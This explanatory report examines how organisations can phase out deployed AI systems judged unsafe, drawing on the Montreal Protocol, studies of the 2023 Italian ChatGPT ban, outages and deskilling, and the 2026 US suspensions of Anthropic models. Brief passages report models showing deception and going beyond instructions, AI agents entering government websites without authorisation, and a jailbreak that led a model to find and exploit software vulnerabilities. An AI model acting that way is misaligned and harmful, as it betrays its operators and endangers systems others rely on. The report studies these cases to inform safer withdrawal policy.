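# Phasing out deployed AI systems later judged unsafe without operational collapse

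## What it means to withdraw an AI system that organisations depend on

Withdrawing an AI system means ending or limiting its availability after organisations have begun to use it. A withdrawal may be sudden, as when a company or government shuts off access overnight, or it may be a phaseout, which proceeds in planned steps towards a final date. In either case, a government, the company that supplies the system, or an organisation that uses it has judged the system unsafe or otherwise unacceptable.

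Leaving an AI system running after it has been judged unsafe prolongs the danger, but removing it at once may stop work that people need. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort incoming referrals by urgency, and its doctors discover that the model underrates the urgency of a certain kind of heart complaint. Every further day of use puts some patients at risk. But if the hospital switches the model off immediately, and the clerks who used to sort referrals have moved to other jobs, the referrals pile up and other patients wait too long. A phaseout is meant to prevent operational collapse, which is the failure of an essential service because someone removed a system before anything could take over its work.

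The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the company that supplies the model is the provider. Sorting referrals is a workflow, a task or chain of tasks that runs through the system. The hospital's dependence is the extent to which that work would stop or worsen without the model, and it is largely determined by what could replace the model. The replacement could be a substitute, which is another model, product or method that can do the same work, or a fallback, which is a tested way to keep working in the meantime, such as an older model or a manual procedure.

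Declining to release a model is much easier than withdrawing one that organisations already depend on. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October debut because the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI lost a product launch, but no customer had built a workflow on the model. No outside work stopped either when the company deactivated another unreleased model, which according to Fortune (2026) had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By contrast, Washington cut customers off from two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, from June 2026 until July, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

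### Service access and held weights

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The simplest way for a deployer to use a model is to buy it as a service. The weights stay on machines the provider controls, and the deployer sends requests and receives answers over the internet. Alternatively, the deployer can obtain the weights, often by downloading them, and run the model on its own hardware.

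Under service access, the provider keeps control of every request. It can close one customer's account, refuse one category of task, swap in another model or end the service for everybody. It can also limit particular features to particular users. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later held back, it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Businesses got the model first so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A provider that can release a model in stages has the technical means to withdraw it in stages, for instance by keeping it available to hospitals for some months after other customers have lost it.

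Those same controls allow an abrupt stop. A government can order a single company to withdraw the system, and every deployer may lose the model in the same hour, even if it has no fallback.

When a deployer holds its own copy of a model's weights, the provider cannot shut the model off. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed a model whose weights it meant to publish, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The provider can stop offering the download and a government can forbid further use, but neither step deletes existing copies, and nobody has a full list of the copies of a published model. The deployer is therefore safe from an overnight cut-off and can wind down its use at whatever pace the law allows.

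What a withdrawal can achieve depends largely on how organisations access the model. A provider can withdraw a model offered only as a service quickly and almost completely, and the main danger is doing so before deployers are ready. If the model's weights have spread, work is unlikely to collapse overnight, but an order to stop using the model is effective only if each holder complies, which those most likely to misuse it are least likely to do.

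### Grounds for withdrawal

One ground for withdrawal is that a model can do something gravely harmful, whether at the request of a malicious user or on its own. GPT-6 Astra currently has such a capability but has not been withdrawn. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy by which the company matches precautions to risks. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections. A dangerous capability need not rule a model out if the safeguards around it hold, but thousands of organisations may already rely on the model by the time its provider learns that they do not.

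Unreliable behaviour is a separate reason to withdraw a model. The model may deceive users, make serious mistakes or overstep its instructions when nobody has asked for anything harmful. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, exceeded their instructions. Some had entered government websites without authorisation.

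A system may also work as its makers intended and still have unlawful effects. A recruitment tool that rejects women more often than equally qualified men might break discrimination law, however accurate its other predictions are. A deployer may also distrust the supplier, regardless of its view of the model. It may fear that the company will pass on data, change the product without notice or refuse service at a bad moment. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 is an example of such distrust. Semafor reported that on 3 September the department affirmed its ban on Mythos.

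The reason for withdrawing an AI system limits the remedies. If one capability is the problem, the provider may be able to block that function and leave the rest running. If a new version behaves erratically, an older one can serve as a fallback, but this doesn't help a deployer that distrusts the provider, which supplies both. Sometimes only one use of a model has unlawful effects, so an employer must stop screening applicants with it but may still use it to translate documents.

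People who look at the same facts may also disagree about whether a system is unacceptable at all. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical threshold. A few days earlier Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported both positions and added that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defines the threshold, most of which dated from 2023; two weeks later Astra was on the market.

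People also disagree about who should judge whether a system is unsafe. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that a private company had made it. The disagreement is likely to be sharper over a deployed system, because deployers who would lose a working tool have their own reasons to doubt the judgment.

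### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have faced a comparable task with chemicals. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a 1987 treaty, now controls nearly 100 man-made substances, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary, *The Montreal Protocol*.

The best known of these substances are the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Chemists created them in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were flammable and noxious. CFCs are neither, and by the mid-1970s manufacturers relied on them for cooling, aerosol sprays, cleaning electronic components and blowing foam, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's explainer *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). At one time almost all refrigeration and air-conditioning systems contained them, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's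 *What emissions from human activities lead to ozone depletion?* (2010). The other relevant substances are halons, which put out fires, and methyl bromide, a toxic fumigant that was once the second most widely used insecticide in the world.

The stability that made CFCs convenient also made them dangerous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published research suggesting that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from the most harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists confirmed a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that year and the Montreal Protocol two years later.

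The Montreal Protocol at first required developed countries to cut their CFC consumption from 1986 levels by 20% by 1994 and by 50% by 1998, and only to freeze halon consumption at its 1986 level. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* describes how governments tightened these terms after new data showed worse damage than scientists had expected. In 1990 they agreed on a complete phaseout by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the end of production in developed countries forward to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs. The promise to halve CFC use had become a ban within five years, as the evidence grew stronger and substitutes came onto the market.

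The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each obligation and let them increase their use of the chemicals in the meantime. These countries had argued that they needed the chemicals for economic development and that industrialised countries had emitted almost all the CFCs then in the air. Since 1991 a Multilateral Fund has helped them pay for the change.

| Substance | Main uses | End of production in developed countries | End of production in developing countries |
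|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Refrigeration, air conditioning, aerosols, solvents, foam | 1996 | 2010 |
| Halons | Fire extinguishing | 1994 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigation in agriculture | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Transitional replacement for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

These dates have exceptions. EPA's *Exemptions to the Phaseout* lists, among others, CFCs in inhalers for asthma and methyl bromide for certain farm uses.

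The bans apply to production and consumption. Under the treaty, a country's consumption is what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports, according to NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* This measures new supply, so a shop that kept running a freezer it had filled with CFCs before the ban added nothing to the figure. The controls also don't cover feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals. Governments left them out on the assumption that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) examine the harm from that exclusion in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

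Every country, 198 in all, is bound by the treaty as a Party. The Parties take decisions at a yearly meeting, most recently in Kigali in November 2026. They can add new chemicals by amendment, but they need only an adjustment to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers. An adjustment automatically binds every ratifying country.

The Parties get technical advice from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which dates from 1990. Its rules appear in *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. TEAP has about 18 to 22 members, and specialist committees of about 20 people each work under it. Governments nominate the members, but current representatives of a Party may not serve, and members take no instructions from governments, industry or campaign groups. The panel reports by consensus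 and must record minority views. It assesses questions such as whether a substitute exists and what that substitute can do, and leaves policy to the Parties.

By November 2026 the Parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Emissions fell less, by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022 according to NOAA, partly because old refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers still leak and feedstock use continues. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Weather increased ozone loss in 2026, but NOAA (2026) still considers long-term recovery on track.

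The Montreal Protocol is a useful comparison for AI because it removed substances on which medicine, farming and fire safety relied, where a badly timed stop could have caused deaths or lost harvests. Every Party reports its data each year, and the meetings' decisions and TEAP's reports show which uses received extra time and why. No comparable archive exists yet for AI withdrawals. The record also includes difficult cases, such as aircraft, which still carry one of the halons. An IISD explainer cites a projection that they would do so for at least another 50 years if separate rules on persistent chemicals banned the alternatives. The explainer also attributes much of the treaty's success to the existence of substitutes and argues that it would not have worked without them.

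Chemicals and AI models are nonetheless very different. Factories must keep making a chemical because its users consume it, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and run them indefinitely. A provider can also alter a model or switch off its own service remotely, whereas a chemical's properties stay fixed. Experts dispute how dangerous a given model is, while instruments can measure a chemical's harm.

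## What organisations lose when an AI system is removed

The tonnages that governments report under the Montreal Protocol give a rough idea of how heavily a country relies on a chemical, but there is no comparable unit for dependence on AI. A provider can count requests or subscribers, but the number of requests is a poor guide to what would happen if the system were removed.

### Measuring dependence

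Before removing an AI system, a deployer has to find out how many workflows depend on it, how long each can stop before someone is harmed, how long a replacement would take, and how much of the work staff can still do without it.

Suppose a hospital has two AI tools. Its doctors use one, a language model, to draft 600 discharge letters a day. A letter can wait two days, the hospital can switch to another model in one day, and any doctor can write a letter from scratch. The radiotherapy department uses the other about twice a month to plan treatment for a rare tumour. Patients with this tumour can safely wait two weeks, but testing and approving a substitute would take 14 weeks, and the physicist who used to draw up the plans by hand has retired.

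| | Discharge letters | Rare-tumour plans |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 600 a day | 2 a month |
| Longest safe stop | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| Time to replace the tool | 1 day | 14 weeks |
| Work staff can do unaided | All of it, more slowly | None |
| Time without cover | None | 12 weeks |

The time without cover is 12 weeks, which is the time needed to replace the system minus the longest it can safely be stopped. Five or six tumour patients would arrive in that time and all would wait too long, so they would lose an essential service. Removing the letter tool would inconvenience hundreds of doctors by slowing their work, but it would endanger nobody.

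The workflows that rely on an AI system are hard to count, because employees don't always tell their employer what they use. Many use free public AI tools even where company policy prohibits it, according to Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It*, published after ChatGPT had failed for 34 hours. An inventory based on software licences would miss that work.

Researchers have also developed questionnaires that measure how dependent someone is on large language models (LLMs). *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used part of one, the LLM-D12, to select heavy users for an experiment. On a scale from 6 to 36, a content creator who used LLMs more than 20 times a day scored 16, the lowest in the group, while an English teacher who used them six to ten times a day scored 26. The group had only ten people, but the scores fit the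 hospital example, in which the more heavily used tool is easier to remove.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then about four months old, over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. The ban gave economists a natural experiment, because it cut off developers in Italy while those in neighbouring countries kept access.

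The first analysis came out within three weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, for over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. It compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. The paper reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

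In that figure, "output" means only the chance that a developer published a release, a packaged version of a program, on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their activity showed no statistically significant change.

Italians also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, use of hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost the two days to finding ways to regain access.

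Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. They used broader measures of output and found no significant overall effect on its quantity or quality. But Italian developers became about a third less likely to close an issue (a logged bug or request) on a given day. Those with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that novices hadn't been able to tell when ChatGPT's answers were faulty.

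In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban and did find a loss. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. When developers lost access, their output (new projects, saved changes and code submitted to projects) fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more. ChatGPT had raised output most among novices, the group that did better without it in the other study.

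Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Software goes through cycles of design, coding and testing, so a few days may be too short to show a loss. Timing could also explain the novices' results, since their advantage in the shorter study was already shrinking after two days. The longer study is probably the better guide to the effects of a lasting removal.

A loss of about 6% over four weeks is substantial but far from a collapse. It doesn't measure what developers would lose if all AI tools disappeared, because Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky regard their estimates as a lower bound because some users got around the ban, although Bonabi and colleagues concluded that such workarounds had little influence on theirs.

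### Outages and days without AI

Service outages have since repeated the Italian experiment on a smaller scale, and they are becoming more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports on an analysis of US user complaints by Ookla, an internet-monitoring company, which counted the days when one of four major AI apps drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. There were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. These counts show that users noticed a failure, but they don't measure the work users lost. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper, doesn't measure lost work either. It uses Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 to study how attached people were to the tool.

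*AIDA* (2026) comes closer to measuring lost work. It combines a register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers with trading records from the blockchain networks Ethereum and Base, where people run programs that profit from small price differences. During hours when OpenAI's services were down, the number of new programs launched on Base fell to 76% of normal, with an uncertainty range of 59% to 99%. Two days after an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators launching trading programs fell to 88% of normal. Programs already running kept trading as before.

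Other organisations could see the same split between using AI to build software and using it to run software. A company that used a model to write its payroll software keeps the software when the model is removed, and loses only the ability to change it quickly. A company whose payroll software sends every payslip to a model for checking may be unable to pay anyone that day. Both might report that their payroll "uses AI", but the second can safely go without the model for far less time.

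In a diary study by Oh and colleagues, ten frequent LLM users in South Korea, six of them students, went without the tools for four working days and made an entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. They put tasks off or abandoned them, accepted rougher writing and found that jobs took longer than expected. Some turned to other people and found them more helpful than the model. Several felt that they understood their work better or that it was more their own.

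These participants knew they would get their tools back after four days, so it made sense to put work off. People in an outage can usually expect the same. After a permanent removal, the postponed work would pile up, so short interruptions tend to understate the loss. But people who know a tool is gone for good have more reason to learn another way of working, and outages and four-day experiments are too short for that.

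It is also becoming harder to find people willing to work without AI, even for research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has been measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. In February 2026 it reported that significantly more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). A cut in participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour had also affected who joined. METR considers its new data unreliable and thinks the refusals probably make its estimate of the speed-up too low. If so, the data leave out the developers who would lose most from a removal.

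When only one model is withdrawn, as in the suspension of Fable 5, customers may still have the provider's older models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) is a study of code that developers published with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and its main analysis covers five model upgrades. If better models did not increase the amount of work done, going back one version may not reduce it much, at least in ordinary programming.

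The studies of bans, outages and abstention all measured output or convenience. Most open-source code and new trading programs can wait a few weeks. A benefits office can't use a 6% fall in GitHub activity to predict whether its claimants would go unpaid if it removed an AI system.

### Whether staff can still do the work

Medical research is closer to essential services, and it addresses whether people can still work unaided after getting used to AI. Most of the debate concerns one study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether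 the AI was on.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without its help in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived.

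A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes, and Poland made a large one in the middle of the study when it suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tiredness or lack of time might explain the lower detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might merely have changed their habits.

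The study's data give further reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed. In the study's favour, the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, and the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

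Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the tool is absent or wrong. Staff need those skills once the AI is withdrawn, so the new label offers hospitals little reassurance. The distinction may matter more for the withdrawal timetable, since a doctor can probably change a habit faster than relearn a skill. In a reply printed with the letter, three members of the study team wrote that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

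The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell while they still had AI for other patients. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after AI is removed. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

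| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Their result is encouraging but not conclusive, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the margin of error for the experienced group is wide enough to include a moderate decline. The experienced doctors' results also hadn't improved with AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

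Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and judged that the research does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. The doctors in both colonoscopy studies had learned to work without AI before they used it, but a student in the Korean diary study had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. Someone like her has no earlier skill to recover, and the studies of experienced doctors do not show how long she would need to learn.

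Removing an AI system can leave an organisation with too few staff, even if those who remain have kept their skills. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support reduced the work of reading breast scans by 44%. If a screening programme cut its staff to match and then lost the AI, it would need almost 80% more reading capacity to get back to where it started.

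The colonoscopy studies measured the quality of an essential service. Patients still had their examinations, but doctors may have missed growths in some patients. A manager who checks only whether the clinic stays open after the AI is removed would not notice this kind of loss.

### Indirect and shared dependence

A deployer may depend on a model indirectly, without a contract with its provider. A law firm might buy a document-search program, for example, without knowing that the program sends each query to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The firm can discover this dependence only by asking its software supplier, and if the model is removed, how soon the firm gets a replacement depends on how fast the supplier can switch to another model.

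What organisations lose depends partly on whether an order names a product or a model. The Italian ban blocked ChatGPT but not GitHub Copilot, although OpenAI's technology powered both. If the authority had banned the underlying models instead, Copilot users would have lost their assistant too. Providers also depend on their own suppliers. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT and other services.

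Many organisations may depend on the same AI system and would lose it together. This shared dependence can cause trouble even while the system works. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses unexpected ChatGPT outages to study small investors who take advice from the chatbot, and argues that relying on it turns individual errors into a risk for the whole market. When investors err separately, many of their mistakes cancel out, but if thousands ask one chatbot, they may make the same mistake at the same time.

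When several providers of an essential service depend on the same AI system, the time they can safely go without it may be shorter. A hospital that loses its system for planning tumour treatment can send patients to a hospital in the next city, but not if every hospital in the region used the same system. Replacing the system may also take longer, because all the hospitals will need the same few suppliers and safety testers. Asking each hospital separately how it would cope could miss this shared dependence, because ten hospitals could each honestly report that they would send patients to one of the other nine.

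## Two withdrawals in 2026: a sudden cut-off and a seven-month removal

In 2026 the US government twice made organisations stop using Anthropic's AI models. In June it barred foreigners from using two new models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer the same evening. The other withdrawal began in February, when President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and ended in October.

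### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

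At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Governments normally use export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

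The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans, whom the directive didn't cover. Fortune (2026) reported that both models went offline late that evening. If the government had allowed a few weeks, the company might have found a way to verify nationality and keep serving Americans.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or word requests to get around the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

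Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it. The government's letter gave no details of the concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring recalls over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

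Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, attackers lost little when Fable 5 was switched off. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named competitors' models that others could check, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

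The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* counted 18 days until the controls were lifted, while McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19 until customers got the model back. Mythos 5 had the weaker safeguards but returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

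Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. By Anthropic's count, it stops the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

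The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable future models, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The company and the government had no such scale to refer to in their arguments in June. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily someone could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion.

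The directive restricted who could use the models, but the remedy was a new classifier that restricts what one of them will do. Foreigners have access to Fable 5 again. Axios noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. Officials may have based the order on nationality because export law let them control that, even though their main worry was the safeguards. A power to suspend one function of a model would have addressed that worry better and left the rest of Fable 5 running.

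### What the suspension cost customers

The documented effects on customers are mostly commercial. Customers lost Anthropic's most capable public model without warning. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*, when the model returned, those on most paid plans could use it for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July and then had to pay with usage credits. This gave them fewer free days than Anthropic had originally offered. Businesses that bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for their cloud provider to restore it. McCann warned companies not to expect a simple return to business as usual, given the new safeguards and terms.

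There is no sign that an essential service failed, and a failure would have been surprising because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. A company that had moved a workflow to it could return to its previous model, since all of Anthropic's other models stayed up. Anthropic said it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but very few of them can have given up their old way of working in that time.

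The suspension therefore provides almost no evidence of what happens when organisations have built on a model for years. But customers did have fewer alternatives than usual. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, again at the government's request, so others might not have been able to switch to a brand-new model from a competitor.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

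The Pentagon had used Claude for much longer. US defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that by early March 2026 no other company had models running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

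The military used Claude mainly to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns in them and summarise the results. Claude did some of this work inside the Maven Smart System, a data platform that the software company Palantir runs for the military. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the military was using Claude in that war.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee.

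The Pentagon replied that law and policy already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said, "At some level, you have to trust your military" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). A senior official also called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. In mid-February, the same official told Axios that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" if it dropped the company (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

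The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over contract terms, so the case shows how a large organisation removes a model, not how it responds to a safety finding. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe or insecure, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He threatened either to blacklist Anthropic or to use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

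The Pentagon later described Claude as a security risk but kept using it for months in a war, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that it was dangerous. An organisation that had found a real fault would have had to limit the harm during those months, for instance by having people check the model's output or removing it from the riskiest work first. The case offers no evidence on how well such measures work.

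### One order, two speeds

On the afternoon of 27 February Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the "Department of War" (the administration's name for the Pentagon) six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that Anthropic would provide its services for no more than six months, to allow a "seamless transition". He also banned every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a handover.

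Civilian agencies had no such period and began to cut off access the same day. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked Claude immediately. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received an alert that the department would disable Claude, and on 2 March they were told to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would have been the first step in an orderly phaseout.

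At least one agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, told its teams to pause any work it was funding that used Anthropic's AI. The agency looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The court's account doesn't include how long the pause lasted or what it delayed. A judge blocked the orders on 26 March, so the civilian cut-off had legal force for only about four weeks.

### The Pentagon's memos and moving deadline

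The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo on 6 March to carry out Hegseth's post. It gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using them in Pentagon work.

Davies reserved for herself the power to grant exemptions. Under the memo, these "will only be considered for mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations", and only "where no viable alternative exists". A unit requesting one "must submit a comprehensive risk mitigation plan for approval". The criteria resemble those for an essential-use exemption under the Montreal Protocol, although here a single official applied them.

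On 2 April Davies issued a second memo, nearly identical to the first, and the 180 days began again. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* traced how the deadline moved:

| Instruction | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

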